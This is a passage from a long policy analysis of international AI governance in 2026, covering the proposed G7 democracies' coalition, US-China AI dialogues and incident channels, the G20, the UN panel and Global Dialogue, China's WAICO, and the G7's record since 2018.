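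Macron expected progress within weeks, but the first beneficiaries were American. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick called the organisations he exempted "trusted partners", and those that Anthropic described were US operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". An ally admitted on those terms could use the models but would have no vote on who else got them and no protection against removal.

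### What the order taught allies

On the way to the summit, Carney said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", and he told an audience in Dublin that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". In *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, Kelvin Chan (2026) also quoted Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, who said a cut-off could leave Europe or Canada in an "extremely vulnerable position".

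Macron argued that sharing Mythos more widely was in Washington's own commercial interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might be cut off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch". The problem soon extended beyond one company, when OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the US government's request.

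Allied governments responded by asking for access while planning alternatives. They had begun doing both before the order. Canada had announced a plan early in June to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies, and the European Commission had proposed laws to reduce reliance on American technology. The shutdown made these projects look more urgent, but Europe and Canada still lacked the chips to replace American models quickly.

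This is awkward for the coalition because its members would give up trade with China in return for access to American technology, and in June they learned that they could lose that access overnight without having done anything hostile. Washington could address this by promising to notify and consult members before any future restriction. But that would limit its freedom to act in an emergency, and Lutnick's letters suggest it is unwilling to accept such a limit.

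### A bargaining stage or a lasting aim

People who favour exclusion have different aims, and some want to use it as pressure to obtain a deal. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade so that China agrees to a mutual slowdown in AI development. Salib thinks China will never sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the limits have to bind both sides.

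Others see keeping the lead over China as the goal itself. If only democracies can be trusted to set the norms for AI, then a deal that let China catch up would be a failure, even if China kept its promises. Anthropic's *Two scenarios* opens closer to this view, claiming that democracies must lead and that any help to China in catching up is a mistake.

The two versions can call for the same chip controls today, but they undermine each other. A threat works only if complying ends it. Suppose that throttling would harm China twice as much as accepting limits on its AI development. China would then gain by accepting the limits only if it thought the United States was more likely than not to hold back the throttling in return. Each American statement that China must always stay behind makes that seem less likely. A coalition that wanted a deal would have to specify in advance what China could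 do to end the restrictions, while one that wanted a lasting lead would have no reason to.

Since the lunch, Amodei's statements have moved partway towards a deal. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. But he kept the older argument that refusing to build AI leaves it to "authoritarian powers". That month he also told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China". Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, took this remark as proof that Amodei was promoting an AI cold war.

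The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. In December, Amodei said he would support a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, and he warned against the United States delaying alone (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*).

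That condition requires Beijing's consent, so Amodei needs an agreement with the government he wanted to shut out of the chip trade. He can hold both positions if he sees the chip controls as bargaining leverage. A freeze might also rest on a treaty between Washington and Beijing, which would bind China without giving it a seat in the democracies' institution.

The US government has also combined pressure with talks. In May 2026 it agreed with China to work on AI guardrails, though few details had emerged by the time of the summit.

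### Would exclusion build up a rival?

Critics expect exclusion to push China to make its own chips and gather its own partners. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that competition, with the United States trying to slow Chinese developers, has already held back work on an international framework for safe AI. On the day of the Évian lunch, China's foreign minister invited all countries to join the organisation Beijing was setting up. The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) contrasted Chinese models that anyone can download with American ones that require subscriptions and increasingly fall under export controls. A government that downloads a model does not have to worry about suddenly losing access to it.

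Supporters can reasonably reply that China wants to make its own chips whatever the democracies do, and that Huawei is still far behind Nvidia. Selling China more advanced chips would strengthen its developers at once, in exchange for a restraint that Beijing has not promised. This argument holds as long as the gap lasts, though how much leverage the controls give is a separate question.

They can also point out that the plans made at Évian did not cause China to set up its organisation, which it announced in July 2025, almost a year before the lunch. But the plans may still help the organisation recruit members. A government in Africa or South-East Asia that the US does not regard as a trusted partner gets nothing from the coalition, and it can use Chinese models for free. The coalition could compete by offering reliable access to many more countries. That would be hard to combine with tight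 control over who uses the most dangerous models, which was one of the coalition's main purposes.

### What the companies gain

The people who proposed the coalition at Évian also stood to profit from it. If allied governments adopt American-led standards and exclude Chinese suppliers, American companies face less competition in some of the world's richest markets. Gomez wants a democracy to hold second place, which would benefit Cohere because it is competing for that position.

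Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how company heads have used the threat from China. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang later attended the Évian lunch for Meta. In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called a Chinese victory the greatest risk of AI. Companies can use this version of the argument to ask for both protection from foreign rivals and freedom from rules at home.

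A self-interested argument can still be correct, and not all the companies at Évian made Andreessen's case. Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for mandatory outside testing of advanced models and for government power to block dangerous ones, including his own company's. Refusing Chinese-owned customers also costs Anthropic sales, though it may earn the company goodwill in Washington.

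Statements deserve more weight when they go against the speaker's interests, so Amodei's call to slow down is better evidence of sincere concern than his call to keep chips from China, which hurts his competitors. But a full pause would hurt Anthropic most, and he has made that conditional on China's agreement, so the company would lose nothing from it until China agreed.

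## The case for having China among the founders

Amodei would support a pause only as part of a freeze that included China, so Chinese officials would eventually have to negotiate its terms. Some people conclude that Chinese officials should take part from the beginning, because a government seems more likely to admit inspectors under rules it helped write than under rules its rivals wrote.

People who hold this view disagree about where the founders should meet. Some want the United States and China to settle the essentials between themselves and let other states follow. Others prefer the G20, where China is already an equal member. Still others would let every state be a founder, either through the United Nations or through WAICO, the organisation China is setting up in Shanghai.

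### What China says about who should govern AI

Chinese officials say every state should have an equal part in governing AI, whatever its political system. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 put respect for sovereignty and "a development orientation" alongside safety and open cooperation, as translated in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026).

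By that standard the G7 is the wrong place to start. Beijing objects to the G7's terms of entry as well as its size when it calls the group an "elite club". Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, observe that the G7's Hiroshima code ties AI governance to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A Chinese laboratory could pass every safety test the G7 devised and China would still fall short, because it is a one-party state. The G7 could drop the requirement of democracy for a new institution, but all seven governments would have to agree, and the people who want a coalition of democracies would object.

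The other claim is that the two strongest AI powers have a special responsibility. In May 2026, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China and the United States "need to work together" on developing and governing AI, for the "common welfare of the international community" (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In September, Beijing called its dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

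The two claims fit together less well than Chinese officials suggest. If Washington and Beijing settle matters as the leading powers, the other 191 members of the United Nations do not have an equal part. But neither claim makes China a junior partner, and China is not alone in wanting to avoid that position. Few people would expect the United States to join a body whose rules Beijing had written, however generous the terms.

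### Washington and Beijing first

The case for starting with the United States and China rests on their share of the world's AI computing power. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI found about 90 percent of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers in these two countries. If both governments accepted a limit, nobody else would have the machines to exceed it by much.

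Two parties also have only one relationship to sort out. If governments decide independently, two rivals that each reject one draft in six would agree about as often as seven friendly governments that each reject one in twenty. Rivals may agree less often than this, since each may reject a proposal simply because the other wants it.

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out most of it between them during the Cold War, and nearly every other state eventually joined, including China. India never joined because it objected to a treaty that let five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbade them to everyone else.

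Official talks on AI between Washington and Beijing are recent and have already lapsed once. The two governments first met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. That November, their presidents affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a Chinese academic account from Fudan University, a new American administration then took office and the second round never made it onto the agenda.

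Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May 2026 revived the talks. He said afterwards that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", and China confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on the subject for Washington, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices so that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". As Fudan University pointed out, this steered the talks away from the two states' military rivalry and towards common enemies, such as terrorists and criminal groups.

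The next summit, in Washington in late September, produced two standing arrangements. On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out chip export controls. By the time Xi flew home six days later, both governments had announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole, though analysts valued the new working groups because they might stop disputes from escalating.

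The two governments use different names for the dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had adopted the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are otherwise almost identical, so the difference is probably only in wording.

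Their attitudes to rules differ more. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi used the visit to call for AI to remain under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He also warned that "our interests will not always coincide". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that nothing in the arrangement commits either country to slow its AI development.

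Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. It was their third meeting that year. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The 2024 Lima statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which very few people can make. The new understanding is far broader but much vaguer, and neither side has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

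BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further, reporting that the leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. That phrase should be read with caution because, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump repeated his opposition to global AI rules at the same summit.

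The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, but it too has gaps. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The two sides also need to agree in advance which incidents they must report. If American officials warn Beijing that a model has escaped its developer's control, they reveal both how capable the model is and that an American company made a mistake. Without an agreed threshold, they will be tempted to wait and see whether they can fix the problem quietly.

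Sceptics of this route can say that the two governments have agreed only on things that require them to give up little. Both want to keep frontier models away from criminals and to avoid an accidental war. They have left their real disagreements, over chips and the pace of development, out of the agreements.

The chip dispute in 2026 supports the sceptics. Around the time of the Beijing summit, the US Commerce Department approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not the company's best, to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 chips each. US rules required the chips to pass through the United States for testing and gave the US government a share of the revenue, and Chinese officials worried about tampering. By late May, Nvidia had not delivered any. Fudan University called chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks. Just before the Shenzhen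 meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chips again. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the new curbs would test the limits of the détente.

Supporters can reasonably reply that a narrow agreement can be worth having without a broad one. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles. In July, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) argued that the major powers were beginning to agree on the most catastrophic risks while they split over standards and supply chains. The agreements of September and November fit that description.

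This route's hardest weakness to fix is its dependence on two men. "As long as you and I are in charge," Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But the 2024 talks stopped when the US presidency changed, and the next president could let the current ones lapse too. An institution with staff and a founding text would be harder to abandon, but so far there is only a channel and a series of meetings.

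Other countries, including Canada and India, would also have to live with what the two agreed, without having a vote on it. The objection that the G7's founders could lock in their own interests applies more strongly to a pair of founders who hold most of the world's AI compute. In May, Bessent said that the United States would put "U.S. values" into AI best practices and "roll those out to the world", which did little to ease this worry. A defender of the two-power route could answer that the excluded countries are in greater danger while Washington and Beijing have no agreement, and that other states could negotiate the remaining rules later. But India's refusal to join the nuclear treaty suggests that some of them would stay out.

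### The G20

China is already a full member of the G20, so it would not need an invitation or a special status there. Seven of the ten AI powers are full members of the G20, compared with four in the G7, and Saudi Arabia gives the Gulf a seat. Only Taiwan and the Netherlands have no seat of their own.

The G20 also has some history of discussing AI calmly. Turobov (2025), of Cambridge University, examined 71 of its official documents, from China's presidency in 2016 to the Brazilian summit in 2024, and found no language of competition, race or rivalry in the passages on AI. Turobov thinks the members deliberately insulated the subject from great-power rivalry. A less generous reading is that diplomats who need everyone's consent delete whatever might start an argument. The documents don't show which reading is right, and leaving the rivalry out of them did not resolve it.

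The last two presidencies show how quickly the G20's direction can change. In November 2025, under South Africa's presidency, the leaders adopted a declaration in Johannesburg that treated AI mainly as a means of inclusive and sustainable development. The United States, which was next to hold the presidency, took no part, and the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* warned that Washington risked being left out.

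In September 2026, all the G20's members, including China and Russia, backed AI principles that the United States had drafted. The principles advise governments to be cautious about creating new regulatory systems. They favour innovation, existing sector regulators, and rules that address demonstrated harms over hypothetical ones, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the agreement "a historic moment of unity".

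This shows that the United States and China can sign the same text on AI alongside nineteen others, but the text advises against much of what a global AI institution would do. The worst risk from frontier AI, that people lose control of a very capable system, is hypothetical until it happens, so a rule to prevent it has to be made beforehand.

The principles may leave more room for a technology board than they seem to. They favor using existing regulators, and the G20's own Financial Stability Board works by coordinating existing regulators. A technology board that linked national authorities in the same way and left enforcement to them could arguably follow the principles. AI systems had also already broken into real computer networks by the time the G20 approved the text, so at least one kind of harm was no longer hypothetical.

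Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants the group to focus on AI safety. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that people must remain able to direct advanced AI. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Within days, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argued that Britain could use the presidency to lead on global guardrails against the loss of control over AI, but that to do so it "needs the US and China on board".

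The United States and China have already agreed on versions of two of the compact's three elements, a channel for incidents and, at least for military decisions, keeping humans involved. Burnham could ask the other members to join these arrangements, which the two powers have accepted in principle. The third element, independent safety checks, would be much harder to agree on because it would let outsiders judge American and Chinese models. The bilateral dialogue covers only an exchange of testing practices, and each country still evaluates its own models.

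The G20 route also has an advantage in timing that has little to do with China. In 2027 Britain, which wants safeguards, will chair the G20. The United States, which opposes global regulation, will chair the G7 that year, although the G7, as a small group of democracies, is supposed to be the quicker and more ambitious forum.

Still, the chair of the G20 can only propose, and the members decide by consensus. Trump or Xi could weaken the compact to a vague statement of intent, and nobody could force either of them to carry out the result. Britain also chairs for only one year. The G20's focus has moved from development in 2025 to light regulation in 2026, and may move to human control in 2027. If the members want anything to survive the next change of chair, they will have to create a body with its own staff before Britain's year ends. They created one for finance in 2009, during a banking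 crisis that had hurt nearly all of them. The leaders' summit in Miami this December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again, is the last under the American presidency of the G20.

### The United Nations

The United Nations avoids the dispute over who gets invited, because every state is already a member. Its General Assembly has created two bodies for AI, and both did their first substantial work in the summer of 2026.

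The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five of the UN's regional groups. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, co-chair it. Its job is to supply evidence, and its first report, presented in July, covers seven areas from the science of AI to human rights and economic effects. The panel found that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. It also found that policymakers need evidence before they can act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late.

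The panel's chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. That makes it easier for Washington and Beijing to accept the same report, but someone else has to decide how to respond to it.

Governments are supposed to do that in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It was the first international forum on AI to bring together all 193 UN member states, along with companies, scientists and civil society groups. Its sessions covered the opportunities of AI, the divide between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who talked about adoption and economic growth. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027.

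Tanner and colleagues describe mixed reactions among experts who discussed the meeting later that month. Several were optimistic, and more than one saw it as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence how the world governs AI. Others found the discussion abstract and could not see what it would lead to. The Dialogue has permission to meet only once more, although the scientific panel has a three-year remit.

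The two sessions are ten months apart. If the panel's estimate of the doubling time holds, AI agents will by the second session handle software tasks roughly three to six times as long as they could in July 2026. Universal bodies are often criticised as slow, and that criticism has more force than usual for AI. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, also warn of "hollowness", meaning that the new UN mechanisms could exist without achieving much.

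Universal membership also changes what members talk about. The organisers of the Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions before it met. Only governments gave first place to capacity-building, which is help for countries that lack their own computers, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. The governments' ranking makes sense for a government whose citizens have little access to AI, but an institution that followed it would spend most of its effort on something other than the risks of frontier models.

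The UN has an advantage over the G7 and the G20, because any one member can block those groups but no single state can block a vote in the General Assembly. Trump rejected global control in September, but 20 countries still asked UN members that same day to explore a new institution. A majority could set one up over American objections, but it could not make the United States join, and most of the models worth inspecting are American.

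Speed may also depend more on events than on procedure. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) argued that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically possible only in a crisis, when inaction becomes too damaging. If that is right, the useful preparation is to have a forum and a trusted scientific panel ready. The argument depends uncomfortably on a crisis that is serious enough to move governments and mild enough to leave them time to act.

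### WAICO

China is setting up its own AI organisation without waiting for the UN. In July 2025, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, to be based in the same city. Xi promoted the idea at that year's Asia-Pacific summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' meetings. In June 2026 China issued a white paper, and on the day of the Évian lunch its foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited every country to join the organisation. A month later, at the next Shanghai conference, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Asia Times (2026) cites Chinese accounts of AI partnerships at the same event with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South. These may be the 29 signatories without China.

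In a draft from June 2026, Guey and colleagues tried to work out what kind of organisation WAICO would be. They compared it with fourteen other international bodies, laws and declarations on AI, and scored each from its public documents. One score measured how open the membership was, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a universal body. Another measured formal structure, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

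The third score adds up the emphasis each text placed on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracts its emphasis on rights and safety. A body therefore scores above zero if it cares more about development and national control than about rights and safety, and below zero if the reverse is true.

| Body or text | Who may join | Openness (0 to 1) | Orientation | Machinery (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
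| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | 1.00 | +2.0 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Members of the club | 0.40 | +2.0 | 1 |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Any state | 1.00 | 0.0 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | States with shared values | 0.50 | −1.0 | 4 |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | States with shared values | 0.30 | −1.5 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | EU members | 0.33 | −2.0 | 5 |

WAICO is open to any state, sets no test of values and has an agenda built around development. No existing organisation combined these three features, and the only other text that did was China's own 2023 initiative. Guey and colleagues see WAICO as a case of what political scientists call competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to contest the rules of the old ones. On that reading, the G7's membership test helped to create the demand for WAICO.

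The scores need careful reading because the formula treats safety and development as opposites, so a zero could describe a body that is strongly committed to both or one that does little about either. The comparison also puts a founding promise next to working institutions and finished laws, and promises are usually broader, as the paper acknowledges. China could still change the design. The Action Plan lists safety among its principles, so WAICO's high score does not mean that it ignores safety, but the score does suggest that inspecting frontier models was not the main reason for creating WAICO.

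The low score for machinery matters more to a government considering joining. In June, WAICO had a name, a host city and a purpose, but no published charter, budget or voting rule. The July agreement moves it closer to being a real organisation. A prospective member would still want to know whether every state has one vote, who pays, and whether a majority can adopt a decision that China opposes.

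Critics worry about those questions because China is so much stronger than the other members. It proposed the organisation, wrote its first documents and will house its headquarters, and few of the countries it hopes to attract have frontier AI developers. If China also provides most of the money and the models, the others may find it hard to vote against it, even with formally equal rights. Chinese officials make the same objection to the G7.

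WAICO's defenders can point out that a country can host a body without controlling it. The UN is based in New York, and the General Assembly regularly votes against the United States. Early members also have a chance to settle the voting rules and the budget while China is still looking for members and has reason to be generous. A rule that let the other members outvote the host and a budget that did not depend on China would most easily convince sceptics.

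Even with open membership and fair voting rules, WAICO would still lack the United States, which has most of the frontier models. If the United States joined later, it would be entering a body whose rules a rival had written, the same position that China refuses to accept in a G7 institution. Chan and Alden warn that competing regimes, one led by the G7 and the other by China, could split technical standards and disrupt AI supply chains. Competing regimes would also make verification harder, because each body could inspect only the superpower that belonged to it.

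## What the G7 has produced on AI since 2018

WAICO has hardly begun work, so nobody can yet judge how it performs, but the G7 has worked on AI for eight years. Supporters of starting with the G7 claim that seven governments can found an institution quickly and keep it running while others join. The G7's record gives some support to the idea that they can found one quickly, but rather less to the idea that they can keep it running as others join.

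### From a scientific panel to the Global Partnership on AI

The G7 leaders made their first commitments on AI in 2018, at their summit in Charlevoix, Quebec. That year Emmanuel Macron and Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, proposed an international panel on AI modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body whose scientists assess climate research for governments. Such a panel would have given governments a shared account of the risks before they began to argue about rules.

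The United States was the last G7 member to agree to join the panel, because officials in the first Trump administration feared it would lead to heavy regulation and slow American companies down. They agreed in May 2020, after negotiations had narrowed what the panel would do. Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, presented membership as a way for democracies to counter China's use of AI. The founders launched the panel the next month as the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI).

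The United States dropped its resistance after about two years, which offers some encouragement to anyone seeking its support for Canada's technology stability board. But it joined a weaker body than the one Macron and Trudeau had proposed, and it did so partly to compete with China. If it joined a new institution for the same reason, inviting China afterwards would be awkward.

GPAI also had members from outside the G7 from the start. Its founders included Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea, so two AI powers outside the G7 helped set it up. Membership reached 25 in November 2021 and 29 a year later, with Brazil, Senegal and Turkey among the new members. It then stopped growing, and China did not join.

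The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) brought together experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society in four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Canada and France hosted support centres in Montreal and Paris, and the OECD provided a secretariat. GPAI wrote no rules for developers and did not test models. Its topics made sense in 2020, when few governments worried about what the most capable general-purpose models might do, but they left it poorly prepared when governments began to worry about this.

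In July 2024 the members merged GPAI's work with the OECD's. The OECD already ran the secretariat, which limited the change, but GPAI had lasted only four years as a separate organisation. Natorski found that an uncertain budget and friction over French and Canadian dominance had weakened it. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (June 2026), Macron described GPAI as "an initial structure hosted at the OECD" and said governments now had to go further.

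Members of the G7 started an international body on AI, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). It still exists because the OECD, an older organisation with staff and a budget, took it in. A technology stability board founded in the same way would probably need a host too, and the choice of host would affect who could join. China is not a member of the OECD, although GPAI admitted several non-OECD states.

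### The Hiroshima AI Process

The G7's next attempt, the Hiroshima AI Process, was quicker. The leaders launched it at their summit in Japan in May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT appeared. By the end of October they had agreed on eleven guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI and a voluntary code of conduct that turns the principles into actions. Five months is fast for an international text, and is the best evidence in the G7's record that a small group can move quickly. It helped that the US government of the time wanted an agreement.

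Under the code, developers should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, using their own tests and independent outside ones. They should publish what their models can and cannot do, share information about incidents, protect their systems against theft, and help users recognise AI-generated content. The risks they should consider include help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. But the code sets no threshold at which a developer must stop, and each company decides how much testing is enough.

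The code has no enforcement, so Italy's presidency developed a reporting framework in 2024 to let outsiders see who follows it. Developers fill in a questionnaire on how they carry out the code, including how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers so customers, journalists and regulators can compare companies, but nobody audits the answers. A company that lied would risk embarrassment and, in some countries, action under consumer law, but one that admitted to doing very little or never answered would face no penalty.

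The framework opened in February 2025, and 19 organisations had responded by April. Responses from 31 organisations to a revised version became public on 2 October 2026, according to 春夏冬's *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026), a Japanese news report. The number of respondents from outside Japan doubled from 12 to 24, but the number of Japanese companies stayed at seven, even though Japan runs the process and promotes it hardest.

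Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised in advance to answer the first round of the questionnaire. None was Chinese. Accounts of the October round give the nationality only of the seven Japanese respondents, so a Chinese developer may have been among the rest, but there is no evidence of one. The questionnaire involves no inspection and no change in a company's products, and a Chinese laboratory that wanted foreign customers to trust it could fill it in without its government joining anything. If Chinese developers stay away even from this, G7 governments should not assume that they will want to join a stricter scheme later. The code's references to democratic values may be one deterrent, because they make it politically awkward at home for a Chinese company to endorse the code.

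Governments outside the G7 can join the Hiroshima Friends Group, which began in May 2024 for states that support the spirit of the Hiroshima AI Process. The group had 66 members in March 2026, including the EU, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. By August it had 69 countries and the EU. A parallel community of companies and international organisations grew from 38 to 52 members between March and October.

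These numbers show that many states will associate themselves with something the G7 has written, but not that they would accept obligations. The G7 had finished the code before the Friends Group existed, and a government can join the group without changing its laws or making its companies report. Few companies report under the process.

春夏冬 reports that Hisayuki Fujii, Japan's internal affairs minister, told his G7 colleagues in October 2026 that Japan would use the Friends Group to share the G7's values around the world. That is a fair account of the group's purpose, which falls well short of giving its members a say in the rules.

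### The turn to adoption in 2025

At the June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the G7 leaders shifted their focus from AI's risks to increasing its use. In their statement on AI for prosperity, they set up a network of government experts to share AI tools between public services and agreed on a roadmap to help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI.

Marconi (2025), in *Taking Stock of Canada's 2025 G7 Presidency in the Digital Domain*, called this a "digital exception" because the leaders agreed on AI and quantum technology but not on a final communiqué. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* was more critical and listed dangers that needed attention, including model theft, attacks on data centres, AI help with weapons of mass destruction, and loss of human control. Both assessments can be right, because the leaders reached agreement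 easily on helping small firms, which none of their governments opposed.

The ministers returned to the same subject in Montréal that December. The G7's *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025) offered actions that businesses and policymakers "can broadly implement". It referred to "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" AI, whereas the Hiroshima texts had referred to safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

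Some work on risk continued among specialists. In October 2025 the G7 Cyber Expert Group, which brings together financial authorities, encouraged governments to monitor how AI was changing cyber risks (HM Treasury, 2025). National cybersecurity agencies also worked on a list of the minimum information suppliers should give about an AI system's components. This work is useful, but it concerns the security of organisations that use AI more than the behaviour of the most capable models.

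### The texts of 2026

Under France's presidency, the G7 gradually returned to discussing AI's risks. In their declaration of 29 May, the G7 digital ministers (G7, 2026) recognised that criminals or hostile states might misuse AI to carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They also mentioned design flaws and security weaknesses, but not loss of control, and promised a "pro-innovation approach" to the risks they named. Their most practical promise was to start discussions on making countries' risk assessments easier to compare.

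*G7 France*, a book published for the leaders' summit at Évian, predicted that the summit would focus on AI safety and on "establishing strong international governance" for AI. The leaders adopted nine statements, on subjects from cancer to migrant smuggling. None was devoted to AI, although one dealt with children's safety online.

G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) devotes one paragraph to frontier AI. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" its opportunities and risks, and asked the Cyber Expert Group to improve information sharing. Finance officials were a sensible choice if the main fear was that a model like Mythos would help someone break into a bank's systems, but they have no particular expertise in judging whether a developer can control its model.

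After the lunch with AI executives, Macron told reporters that the leaders had agreed to work on a platform where democracies would set common standards for frontier models, and that ministers would meet in September to finalise it. The leaders' written statement does not mention this platform. Macron may have reported the conversation accurately, but a host has an incentive to describe a discussion as an agreement, and the written statement is what the other six governments accepted.

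The digital ministers next met online on 20 October, after a summer in which AI systems had broken into real computer networks. France issued a chair's statement afterwards, which 春夏冬 describes from the Japanese ministry's provisional translation. This time the statement included loss of control, which it says could result from a model's security flaws and unintended behaviour, and it separated these dangers from deliberate misuse by people. It also records that ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before putting a model on the market, and that the G7 needs a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents.

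A chair's statement is the host's summary of a meeting, so it carries less weight than a declaration that all the ministers adopt. The G7 chair's statement mentions loss of control, but the ministers' declaration does not. The events of the summer may explain the difference, since they made the danger harder to ignore. France may also have included in its own summary a point that the United States would not have signed in May.

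The statement stresses the G7's distinctive role as a place for like-minded countries to coordinate on the security of frontier models, but it is much more cautious about how they should do so. Four G7 groups already deal with parts of the subject: a digital working group, a group of national cybersecurity agencies, the Cyber Expert Group in the finance track, and a cyber group under the foreign ministries. Ministers considered several ways to connect them, including a dedicated high-level group that could act in serious, fast-moving incidents, but did not decide to create it.

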